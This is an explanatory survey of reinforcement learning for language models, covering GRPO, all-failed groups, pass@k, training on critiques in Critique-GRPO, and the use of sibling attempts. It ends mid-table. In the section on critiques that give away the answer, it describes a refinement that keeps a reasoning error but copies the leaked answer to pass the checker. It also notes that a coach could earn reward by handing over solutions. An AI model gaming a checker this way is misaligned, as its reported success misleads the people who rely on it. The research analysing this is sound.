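# Combining external critiques with a model's other attempts as feedback in reinforcement learning

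## How does a model learn from a group of its own attempts, and when does it learn nothing?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, something scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. It has become a standard way to improve models at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Usually the model answers each problem several times and learns only from the scores. Two richer kinds of feedback are also available: comments on an answer from an outside source, and the model's other answers to the same problem. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use one or both in training. What they could add depends on how much a model can improve from scores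 alone, and on where the scores fail.

### Policy, attempts, rewards and groups

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the problem and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then draws the next one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) applies the term to the model itself. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a complete answer gives the probability of that answer, so the policy assigns a probability to each possible answer. Training changes the policy by adjusting the model's internal numbers.

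Because the policy samples its answers randomly, it can answer the same problem in different ways. An attempt (also called a rollout or trajectory) is one complete answer sampled from the policy, and its reward is a numerical score. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) uses a simple rule that gives an attempt a reward of 1 if it contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the reward usually depends on whether the program passes a set of checks.

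Tasks of this kind, whose answers a program can check, are called verifiable. Some verifiable tasks have no known best solution, so the program can only measure how good each attempt is. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) train on programming contests of this type in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs*. Chat and creative writing lack even a program that can measure quality, so a second language model usually acts as judge. The arithmetic below assumes rewards of 0 and 1.

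A group is the set of attempts that the trainer samples for one problem in one training step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used groups of 64 attempts, and *DAPO* (2025) used 16. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used eight. Its method, GOLF, combines external critiques with the model's other attempts as feedback.

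### From scores to an update

A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy problem it is what one would expect, and on a hard one it is a rare find. Reinforcement learning therefore compares each reward with a baseline. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict that baseline, and this network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without the second network and takes the average reward of the group as the baseline. The result is the advantage of an attempt, a measure of how much better it did than its group:

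advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread. The training step raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative one. Advantages of greater magnitude produce larger changes, up to a limit per step. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it is part of a key insight or a mistake in the last line.

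The division is contested. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that it inflates the weight of problems on which nearly all attempts agree, because the standard deviation there is small. The paper's variant, called Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out:

advantage = reward − group mean

Most methods that use richer feedback have adopted this form. Huang and colleagues use it in GOLF, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use it in *Critique-GRPO*. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses it in the baseline for its method, SDPO.

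If two attempts in a group of eight succeed, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each success has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The two upward pushes total 1.5 and the six downward pushes total −1.5, so they balance. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, would change the advantages to 1.73 and −0.58.

Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update from such a group points from the average incorrect attempt toward the average correct one. Its strength is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards in original GRPO, and to the square of the standard deviation in the variant that doesn't divide by it. An evenly split group has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a group with one success in eight has 0.33. The group with one success therefore gets about two thirds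 of the weight of the evenly split group in original GRPO, and less than half (0.11 against 0.25) in the variant.

Dropping the division therefore has a drawback for hard problems. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 artificial problems, each represented by a single adjustable probability of success. Over 150 steps, the mean success rate on the hardest quarter rose to 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The simulation had no language model, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

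### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail (an all-failed group), the mean reward is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. Each attempt's term in the update is multiplied by its advantage, so this problem contributes nothing to the update, even though the trainer had to generate eight attempts. Punishing failure harder does not help. *DAPO* gives a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, but the mean of an all-failed group is then −1 too, so every advantage is still zero. A group in which every attempt succeeds also contributes nothing, but this matters less because the policy can already solve the problem.

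If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.02 and N = 8, that is 0.98^8, or about 85%, so a policy that can sometimes solve the problem still learns nothing from most of its groups of attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | All 8 fail | All 16 fail | All 64 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
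| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 0.005 | 96% | 92% | 73% |

For the hard rows, where p is small, *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) approximates the chance of a group with mixed results as N times p. For the 2% problem, this gives 16%; the exact figure is 15%.

Real problem sets contain many such cases. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no update because the attempts would all succeed or all fail, and with groups of 64 the figure would still be 17%. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%, and Bay and Yearick assume these would give no update however many attempts were sampled. This assumption is slightly too strong, because a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem would fail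 all 64 attempts more than a quarter of the time. The share of problems that give no update also depends on how hard they are for the model, so a stronger model would have fewer unanimous failures and more unanimous successes on the same set.

Ordinary training doesn't eliminate the hard problems either. In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small open model, still failed all four attempts on about 29% of its training questions after reinforcement learning on scores alone.

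One answer is to keep sampling until a problem has produced at least one success and one failure, the minimum needed for contrast. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds. This is about 10 attempts at p = 0.1 and about 50 at p = 0.02.

*DAPO* uses a method that takes less computation, called dynamic sampling. It discards every unanimous group and samples other problems until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. Adding this as the last of several changes to a 32-billion-parameter model raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. Dynamic sampling saves computation on problems that gave the model nothing to learn from, but the ones it failed stay unsolved. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that a hard problem will nearly always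 be discarded, and that training drifts toward problems of middling difficulty. A different remedy, injection, adds a successful answer written with the help of feedback to the failed group.

### Two further sources of feedback

When all eight attempts in a group fail, each gets 0, even though one may be a nearly complete proof with a sign error and another may be nonsense. *AutoScaffold* notes more generally that a failed attempt can contain useful reasoning, which is lost when the attempt is reduced to a single number.

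An external critique is text from outside the group about one of its attempts, such as a judge's comments, an error message, a checker's report or the correct answer. In a programming example from Hübotter and colleagues, the environment returned "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero", the line where the program crashed (line 73) and the input that caused the crash. The reward would also have been 0 for a wrong output or a program that ran out of memory, and a programmer would fix those problems differently.

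A sibling attempt is another attempt in the same group, used as feedback. Huang and colleagues call this intra-group feedback. In a simple example from their case study, the prompt asked for ten reasons why AI should not replace humans. One answer omitted the economic effects of automation, while a sibling's list ended with job creation and economic benefits. A model that rewrites the first answer with the sibling's list as feedback can see the missing point, but the list has no indication of which points are worth taking.

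Plain GRPO uses an attempt's siblings, the other attempts in its group, only through their rewards, which help set the group mean. The model never sees their text while it writes or revises another attempt. Using siblings as feedback means putting their text into a prompt. Hübotter and colleagues give the model a successful sibling as a worked solution for the failed attempts, which requires at least one success in the group. When every attempt fails, only failed siblings are available, and GOLF uses those. Feedback is mixed when a method supplies both external critiques and sibling attempts.

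### Two ways to count success

Accuracy is the share of all sampled answers that are correct. Papers often write it as avg@n or mean@n, where n is the number of samples per problem. *DAPO* reports avg@32, and Hübotter and colleagues report avg@16. The other common measure, pass@k (also called best@k), is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

The direct way to measure pass@k is to draw k answers for each problem and see whether any is right, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, draw a larger number n of answers, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

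pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and average over the problems. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. C(n − c, k) counts the choices that contain only wrong answers, so the fraction is the chance that a random selection of k has no correct answer in it. For eight samples with two correct and k = 4, there are 70 selections, of which 15 are all wrong, and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

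Computing 1 − 0.75^4 from the observed success rate of 0.25 gives 68%, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased and gives too low an estimate on average. Their own formula is unbiased, provided that the n samples are independent draws for the same prompt, a condition *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so pass@1 measured this way is the same as accuracy. Some papers use the label differently. For example, *Critique-GRPO*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports pass@1 with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token instead of sampling at random.

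Two models can have the same accuracy but very different pass@4. Suppose each model attempts each of ten problems four times. The first model solves two of the problems every time and never solves the other eight. It gets 8 of 40 answers right, so its accuracy is 20%, and its pass@4 is also 20%. The second model solves eight of the problems exactly once each, so its accuracy is also 20%, but its pass@4 is 80%.

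If these samples were training groups of four, the first model would learn nothing, because two groups are all correct and eight are all failed. The second would get an update from eight of the ten problems. For groups of N attempts, the expected share of all-failed groups is 1 minus pass@N on the training problems, so pass@k indicates how much material is available for the next training step as well as how wide a range of problems the model can solve.

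A high pass@k helps a user only if something can pick out the correct answer. Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem from a version of Codex with extra training on stand-alone functions. Using the tests to select a program solved 77.5% of the problems, while choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%. The best sampling temperature also depended on the number of draws. For one of their smaller models, pass@1 was highest at 0.2, which keeps the draws close to the most probable tokens, and pass@100 was highest at 0.8, which spreads them out.

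A training method can therefore raise accuracy without changing pass@k, or raise pass@k without changing accuracy. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning on scores raises pass@k at all. A comparison of feedback sources should report both measures, including any gain on each from adding sibling attempts to external critiques, or critiques to sibling attempts.

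## What does an external critique add to a right-or-wrong score?

A critique can distinguish between failures that get the same low reward. In an example from *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one system recommends finance books to a fantasy reader, and another recommends fantasy novels this person has already read. How much a critique adds depends on its length and on who or what produced it.

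### From a verdict to a diagnosis

The shortest critique is a verdict on whether an attempt is right or wrong. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, the ICML version of the *Critique-GRPO* paper, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the sentence "The generated solution is incorrect." When an attempt's final answer doesn't match the known one, a program puts this sentence in a prompt next to the failed attempt, and the model then writes a new answer, called a refinement. The sentence contains no more information than a reward of 0, but the reward only affects the update, while the sentence is part of the prompt for the refinement.

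A slightly longer critique also includes the correct answer from the dataset, but it doesn't show where the model's attempt went wrong.

Error messages and failed tests show where or how an attempt failed without giving the solution. They come from running the attempt, so they are accurate about what happened, but the model still has to work out why. A division by zero at line 73, for example, may come from a mistake forty lines earlier. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) identifies misreading the cause of an error as the main way in which feedback from tools fails. Such feedback is also available only where there is something to run or look up.

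The most detailed kind of critique is a step-by-step diagnosis, which assesses each step of the attempt and ends with a verdict. Usually another language model writes it. People can write critiques too, but this is too slow and expensive for training that produces thousands of attempts. A model can also critique itself, which is cheap, but Tayal and colleagues note that this works badly when the critic misses the same kinds of mistakes as the writer. Self-critique also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

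### Problems that scores alone left unsolved

Zhang and colleagues compared three of these kinds of feedback on problems that models still failed after ordinary training. They had models already trained with GRPO attempt each of 4,000 training problems four times, and kept the problems on which all four attempts failed. For each failed attempt, they prepared the bare verdict, the verdict with the correct answer, and a diagnosis by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model then used the feedback to refine the attempt. In the table, a problem counts as rescued if at least one refinement reached the correct answer.

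| Model, after GRPO | Failed all four attempts | Rescued by "incorrect" | Rescued by the correct answer | Rescued by a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.07% | 7.05% | 6.88% | 55.37% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.18% | 11.21% | 12.23% | 66.96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.75% | 8.67% | 10.67% | 20.00% |

The right-or-wrong verdict may not have helped. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, 2.09% of the refinements made after the verdict were correct, and four independent tries at that rate would solve about 8% of the problems. The model might do as well by trying again without the verdict, but the experiment had no control for this.

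More surprisingly, the correct answer helped very little. The program that checked the refinements looked only at the final answer, so the model could have copied it from the prompt, but only 1.98% of the refinements ended with it. Therefore, although GPT-4o saw the answer when it wrote the diagnoses, that alone does not explain their success.

The diagnoses also helped even though many were missing. GPT-4o produced a valid critique for only 60.06% of the failed attempts by Qwen2.5-7B-Base, but because each problem had four failed attempts, 95.10% of the problems had at least one valid critique. "Valid" here means well-formed and usable. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite any critique whose verdict disagreed with the program's, but nobody checked whether the critiques' reasons were right.

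Qwen3-8B, which had learned to reason at length before this training, benefited least. It had failed only about 150 problems, presumably the hardest ones, and it solved about 30 of them after receiving the diagnoses.

### How Critique-GRPO learns from a refinement

A rescue helps with one problem, once. To make it last, Critique-GRPO puts the refinement into the group and trains on it:

1. The model writes seven attempts at a problem. A program gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and GPT-4o writes a critique of each.
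2. If all seven fail, the model refines every one of them, with the problem, the attempt and its critique in the prompt.
3. The program checks the refinements, and the trainer keeps one, choosing a correct one if there is any.
4. The refinement joins the seven attempts, and the trainer computes all eight advantages from their common mean.

If the refinement is correct, the mean reward is 1/8, so the refinement has an advantage of 0.875 and each failed attempt has −0.125. The group, which would otherwise have given no training signal, now pushes the model toward a correct answer. If the refinement also fails, all the advantages are still zero.

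The paper is inconsistent about the second step. Its main text limits refinement to groups with no successful attempt, but the algorithm in its appendix refines every attempt.

The model will have no critique when it answers users, so the update treats the refinement as an answer to the problem alone. This makes the refinement off-policy: the model wrote it with a critique in the prompt, and some of its tokens may be very unlikely without one. Critique-GRPO therefore uses a different update for refinements. If p is the probability of a token given only the problem and the text so far, its term in the training objective is the advantage multiplied by

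p / (p + 0.1)

The size of the resulting push on the token's log-probability is proportional to 0.1p / (p + 0.1)². This peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.1 and falls to about 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.08 at p = 0.01. So the update concentrates on tokens to which the model gives a low but not very low probability, and has little effect on those it would have written anyway. Zhang and colleagues call this policy shaping.

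They also tried a larger share of refinements, up to one for every ordinary attempt. The model's token choices suddenly became much more random late in training, and accuracy fell. A ratio of seven ordinary attempts to one refinement worked best.

### What training on critiques achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained on 4,000 math problems and used eight tests, five in math and three in science and general knowledge. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the eight tests, with greedy decoding.

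| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.04 | 53.23 |
| GRPO | 41.18 | 63.75 |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.66 | 64.46 |
| Critique-GRPO with "incorrect" | 44.62 | 66.03 |
| Critique-GRPO with the correct answer | 45.30 | 66.29 |
| Critique-GRPO with a diagnosis | 47.08 | 68.26 |

The paper's Qwen models gain 4.4 and 3.8 points over Dr. GRPO, which learns from scores alone. The abstract gives gains of 15.0 to 21.6 points, but those are over models without any reinforcement learning, which is a less fair comparison.

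Nearly half of the 4.4-point gain came with a critique that only marked the answer incorrect. Adding the diagnosis brought the other 2.5 points. This difference is much smaller than in the rescue test, where the model solved about eight times as many problems with the diagnosis as with the verdict alone. Part of the gain may come from more tries, since Critique-GRPO can give a hard problem seven attempts and seven refinements, while the GRPO baseline had eight attempts. Giving the baseline the same number of tries would show how much of the gain comes from the critiques.

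The average for Qwen2.5-7B-Base also depends heavily on two short tests. Critique-GRPO scored 62.5% on the 40 competition problems of AMC 2023, compared with 40.0% for Dr. GRPO, and 20.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, compared with 13.3%. These differences amount to nine problems and two problems, and together they account for about 3.7 points of the 4.4-point average gain. Zhang and colleagues report that all their differences are statistically significant (p < 0.01), but a gain that comes mostly from eleven problems needs confirmation elsewhere. Results from two other models provide some. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Critique-GRPO beat GRPO by at least three points on every one of the eight tests, and on the larger Qwen3-32B its average gain over GRPO was about four points.

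The ablation, again on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, begins with GRPO and adds one change at a time. The last column leaves out AMC 2023.

| Version | Average of eight tests | Average without AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.18 | 40.99 |
| Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model | 42.66 | 43.05 |
| With one random refinement per group | 43.26 | 41.94 |
| With a preference for correct refinements | 43.95 | 43.80 |
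| With policy shaping | 47.08 | 44.88 |

Adding the language feedback raised the average by 0.6 points, and reshaping the update raised it by 3.1. On the benchmarks other than AMC 2023, random refinements made the model worse, and shaping added about 1.1 points. The critiques still matter, because shaping applies only to the refinements based on them. But a correct refinement seems to be of limited use until the update is reshaped so that the model can learn from the unfamiliar parts.

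The timing of critiques mattered too. Zhang and colleagues tried finishing GRPO first, then refining the remaining failures and training the model to imitate the successful refinements. The resulting model scored 43.15, about four points below Critique-GRPO, which uses critiques throughout training.

### Why a diagnosis could shorten the search

Zhang and colleagues explain the value of critiques by how many possibilities they rule out. Suppose a solution has 10 steps with 5 options each, and only one sequence of choices is right. A reward of 0 rules out only the sequence the model tried, out of 5^10 = 9,765,625 possible sequences.

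Now suppose that a critique locates the first error. The model can keep everything before it and try another option at that step. If the first error then moves to a later step, the earlier one has been fixed. With at most five trials for each of 10 steps, the model needs at most about 50 trials. If the critique also gives the correction, the model needs only one trial per step, or about 10. For L steps with S options each, the number of trials grows as S^L with only a right-or-wrong score, S × L with the location of the first error, and L with the correction as well.

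Neither a right-or-wrong verdict nor the correct final answer shows where an attempt went wrong, so in the worst case the search remains exponential. This fits the rescue test, where both did about equally badly and the diagnosis did far better.

The benefit is smaller than the argument implies, because a language model doesn't choose its steps blindly. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem needs 50 attempts on average, not millions. The argument also assumes a series of critiques that each repair one step, while Critique-GRPO gives each attempt one critique and one refinement. An attempt with three separate errors would still fail if the critique corrected only the first. However, the argument leaves out that real diagnoses can cover several errors at once and often outline a whole solution.

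The most important assumption in using external critiques is that they are right. If each one is independently right 90% of the time, the chance that ten critiques are all right is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

### When the critique is wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested an extreme case by swapping "correct" and "incorrect" in the conclusions of the critiques. The model's outputs became much more random, and its performance fell. So the content of the critiques matters, and bad ones can do harm, though ordinary errors in a critique are harder to spot than a swapped conclusion.

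One of the paper's examples contains such an error. The problem asks for the maximum of an expression in three positive numbers for which abc + a + c = b. The model wrote a = tan α and c = tan γ, and GPT-4o's critique was that it "incorrectly assumes" b = tan(α + γ). But that step was correct and useful, because the condition gives b = (a + c)/(1 − ac), which is the formula for the tangent of a sum. The refinement failed, and Zhang and colleagues present it as a case of a model failing to follow a critique.

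Checking the verdict doesn't catch this, because the attempt's final answer was wrong. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) notes more generally that a critic can guess a right-or-wrong verdict correctly half the time, so some critiques with faulty reasoning will still reach the right judgement. To address this, the model writes n refinements from each critique, and the critique's reward is proportional to the share that are correct. The reward is seven times as large if the critique judged the attempt wrong, presumably because a correct attempt is likely to stay correct whatever the critique contains.

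On verifiable tasks, checking the refinement also limits the damage from a bad critique, which usually leads to another wrong answer that earns 0 and wastes some computation. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), which uses a weak critic to help train a stronger model, adds a second filter. It keeps a critique only if the refinement is correct and the critique passes a check against a rubric, because a correct refinement may follow a vague or irrelevant critique by chance.

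Other tasks lack this protection, because the judge that writes the critique may also assign the reward. Huang and colleagues warn that training can then reinforce the judge's biases. Still, the judge need not be better at the task than the model. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ten tasks, such as negotiating and imitating a person's writing style. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, which judged nine of the tasks, averaged only 0.469 when it attempted all ten. The trained model averaged 0.678 with GRPO alone and 0.726 with GRPO plus the judge's critiques. Adding the critiques lowered its score on two tasks, and each task had only 100 test examples, so small differences are weak evidence.

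Those critiques also covered qualities that a single score can hide. When the model learned from scores alone, it became worse at keeping secrets in the negotiations. The critiques largely prevented this.

### When the critique gives away the answer

A correct refinement can be as misleading as a wrong critique. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a successful refinement on a problem about a sphere inside a cone. The sphere touches the cone's base and side, and its surface area equals the area of the base. The task is to find the cosine of the angle at the tip. The critique recommended a suitable formula but also stated the answer, 7/25.

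The model's first attempt wrongly concluded that the height of the cone is twice the radius of the sphere. In the refinement, the model kept this error, used the recommended formula and reached the contradiction that the radius is about 0.83 times itself. It then repeated that the tangent of half the angle is 1, but in the last line it used 3/4 without explanation, which gives 7/25.

The program checks only the final answer, so this refinement gets a reward of 1. If it were added to a group of seven failures, training would raise the probability of its whole text, including the error about the height. The model would learn to work backwards from an answer it won't have in actual use. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

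A related problem arose when the critiques included complete expert solutions. The models tended to respond with a short conclusion and the correct answer instead of the reasoning, which made the text less useful for training. Longer diagnoses also didn't help. When their average length rose from about 680 tokens to about 2,080, the average score fell from 47.08 to 46.00.

One precaution is to withhold the reference answer from the critic. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) gives the critic only the problem and the attempt, and instructs it to write concrete hints in under 200 words. Such a critic can still solve the problem itself and reveal the result, and it will make more mistakes than one that sees the answer. The paper also instructs the model to write the refinement as a fresh solution that doesn't mention the critique or the earlier attempt.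 The sphere refinement, by contrast, opens with a promise to address the issues in the critique, which makes no sense in an answer to the problem alone.

Critique-GRPO scored lower when the model writing the critiques couldn't see the correct answers. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own critiques with the answers, the average score was 68.13, almost the same as with GPT-4o. Without the answers it was 66.09, still above GRPO's 63.75. The version without answers also had no external check on its rewards, so the critiques may account for only part of the drop.

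### Training the critic

A critic can learn from the answers that follow its critiques, if a good critique is one that leads to a better answer. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) trained a small critic to critique the output of a fixed GPT-3 more than 200 times its size. The critic's reward was the similarity between GPT-3's revised text and a reference text. This improved the similarity scores by up to 10% in relative terms compared with other ways of generating critiques.

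*Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a coach to give advice on math problems and games. The coach reads a problem and another model's attempt, without the correct answer, and writes advice. It earns a reward if the other model, whose weights stay fixed, then succeeds. On math problems, Qwen3-4B got 67.7% right on the first try and 71.4% when it reread its attempt and tried again. It got 74.4% with advice from an untrained copy of itself and 78.6% with advice from a trained coach. Extra computation doesn't fully explain the gain, since doubling the permitted answer length gave only 77.0%.

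The effect was much larger in FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid with holes and has to discover some of the rules by playing. A critique can therefore supply information that the problem statement doesn't contain. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 7.4% of games at first, 23.4% with an untrained coach and 65.4% with a trained one. It succeeded in 36.5% when it reread its own game instead, so the untrained coach's advice was less useful than the raw record.

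A coach could also earn its reward by solving the problem and passing on the solution. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another version of the coach on advice that had to help with different instances of the same task. This version's advice transferred much better in both of their games. The change made little difference on math, because one problem has little in common with the next.

The right critique also depends on the model that receives it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critique only if it identifies a real weakness, the model acts on it, and that aspect of the output improves. The old critic becomes less useful as the model gets better, so the method alternates between training the critic and training the model. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) also trains its critic alongside the model, and limits the critic to one or two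 suggestions based on the official score.

In Critique-GRPO, the choice of critic made little difference. Training with critiques from DeepCritic-7B, a small model trained specifically for critique, led to an average score of 47.98, compared with 47.08 for GPT-4o and 46.79 for the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. The tests are short enough that these differences could be due to chance, but the small critic did no worse than the other two.

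The model's ability to use a critique may be a tighter limit on what the critique adds. Critique-GRPO trains the model to answer well without one, which is a different skill. In *ReCrit* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy after critical feedback was 40.54% when trained with GRPO, 41.71% with Critique-GRPO, and 51.49% with ReCrit, which trains directly on how answers change in response to feedback. Sun and colleagues train both skills at once by adding an update on the answers the model writes after reading feedback. When they removed this update, the advantage of those answers over ordinary attempts grew at first and then shrank.

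## What can other attempts at the same problem add, and why might they complement a critique?

A critique takes extra computation to generate, and its quality depends on the critic's ability. Sibling attempts need no extra generation because the group already contains them, but GRPO uses only their rewards. What their text could add depends on whether any of them succeeded.

### What successful and failed siblings carry

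A successful sibling, meaning another attempt at the same problem, gives a complete route to the answer that the model can find by itself. Comparing it with a failed attempt may reveal where the failed one went wrong, although two attempts that use different methods may have no lines in common. The successful sibling also contains the final answer, which a model can copy. Self-distillation uses successful siblings heavily.

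Failed siblings contain mistakes to avoid and sometimes correct fragments. In an all-failed group, they are the only siblings available. Knowing the mistakes alone helps little, because eight failures rule out only eight of the millions of possible sequences in the earlier 10-step example. The correct fragments can help much more, but nothing marks them as correct.

*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a model combining parts of its own attempts. The researchers showed Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, four of its solutions to the problem of adding up the divisors of 9! (9 × 8 × ... × 1) that end in the digit 1. All four stated that a multiple of 5 can't end in 1, but only one correctly included the fact that an even number can't either. The new solution used both facts, which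 left only products of 3s and 7s to check. It also used a formula for the prime factors from another solution and added a table that none of the four had. It found 1, 21 and 81, which add up to the correct answer, 103.

### A constructed example with two steps

A hypothetical example shows how useful such fragments could be. Suppose a problem needs two steps, and each attempt gets each step right with probability 0.2, independently. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the probability that all eight attempts in a group fail is 0.96^8, or about 0.72.

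A failed attempt may still have one step right. The chance that all eight fail while both correct steps appear somewhere in the group is

0.96^8 − 2 × 0.8^8 + 0.64^8 ≈ 0.414

The first term is the chance that no attempt has both steps right. The second removes the groups in which one of the steps never appears, and the third adds back the groups in which neither appears, because the second term removed them twice. Dividing 0.414 by 0.721 shows that 57% of the all-failed groups contain both correct steps, but in different attempts.

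But nothing in the attempts indicates which steps are right. A failed attempt has the first step right with probability 0.16/0.96, or one in six, and the same holds for the second step. If the model takes the first step from one failed attempt at random and the second from another, it succeeds one time in 36, less often than if it had started over.

If the model also gets a critique that marks each step as right or wrong but doesn't correct it, the model keeps any correct steps it has and retries the others, each with the usual 0.2 chance of success.

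| What the model uses for one new answer | Chance of success after eight failures |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 4% |
| Siblings, with steps combined at random | 3% |
| One failed attempt with its steps marked | 9% |
| All eight failed attempts with their steps marked | 65% |

In this example neither source is worth much alone. The siblings supply the parts, and the critique identifies the ones to keep.

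The example overstates the benefit of combining critiques with other attempts. A critique that states the correct step makes the other attempts unnecessary. Steps from different attempts may also not fit together, because the second step of one method is often useless in another. However, a real model doesn't combine steps at random, and if it can recognise a correct step, it can do part of the critic's work itself.

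### When the attempts share their mistakes

The most doubtful assumption is that the attempts fail independently. The same model generated all eight, so they may all rest on the same misinterpretation of the problem.

Suppose each step has some chance of being blocked, meaning that a misconception makes all eight attempts get it wrong. The attempts get steps that aren't blocked right more often, which keeps the overall success rate at 0.2 per step and 4% per attempt.

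| Chance that a step is blocked | Chance of getting an unblocked step right | All eight fail | All-failed groups that contain both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 72% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 74% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 81% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 96% | 0% |

Accuracy is the same in every row, so a model's accuracy doesn't indicate how much it could learn from its failed attempts. In the lower rows the missing step has to come from outside, so a critique would have to supply the correct step instead of only marking the steps.

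*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes shared errors in much the same way, with a hidden bias that is either on or off. When the bias is on, many agents become more likely to reach the same wrong answer. The paper calls the result "confabulation consensus".

Models repeat their mistakes. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, collected sets of four wrong solutions by Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to problems from the 2025 AIME and Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The model then tried the same problems again without seeing those solutions. When it was wrong again, its answer matched one of the four earlier wrong answers 37% of the time on AIME and 51% of the time on HMMT. That is a lot of overlap, since these problems have many possible wrong answers.

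Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Multiple-choice questions have few wrong options, which raises this agreement. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Tayal and colleagues similarly conclude from research on debates between models that discussion tends to produce a redundant consensus when the models share biases.

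### Building a better answer without critiques

Several experiments have tested how well a model can use other attempts on its own. In aggregation, a model receives a problem together with several attempts at it and writes a new solution. Venkatraman and colleagues repeat this in a method called Recursive Self-Aggregation, or RSA:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at a problem.
2. For each of 16 new solutions, the method draws four of the existing ones at random, and the model writes an improved solution from them.
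3. The new solutions replace the old ones, and the process repeats, for ten steps in the main experiments.
4. The method picks one of the final solutions at random as the answer.

Nothing scores or critiques the solutions along the way, and the model's weights don't change.

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, instead trained Qwen3-1.7B to combine sets of eight attempts into new solutions in a single round, using GRPO to reward correct ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both papers. Each competition has only 30 problems.

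| Method | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-1.7B, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43.91 | 27.17 | 35.68 | 22.84 |
| Majority vote | 68.33 | 35.00 | 45.89 | 26.72 |
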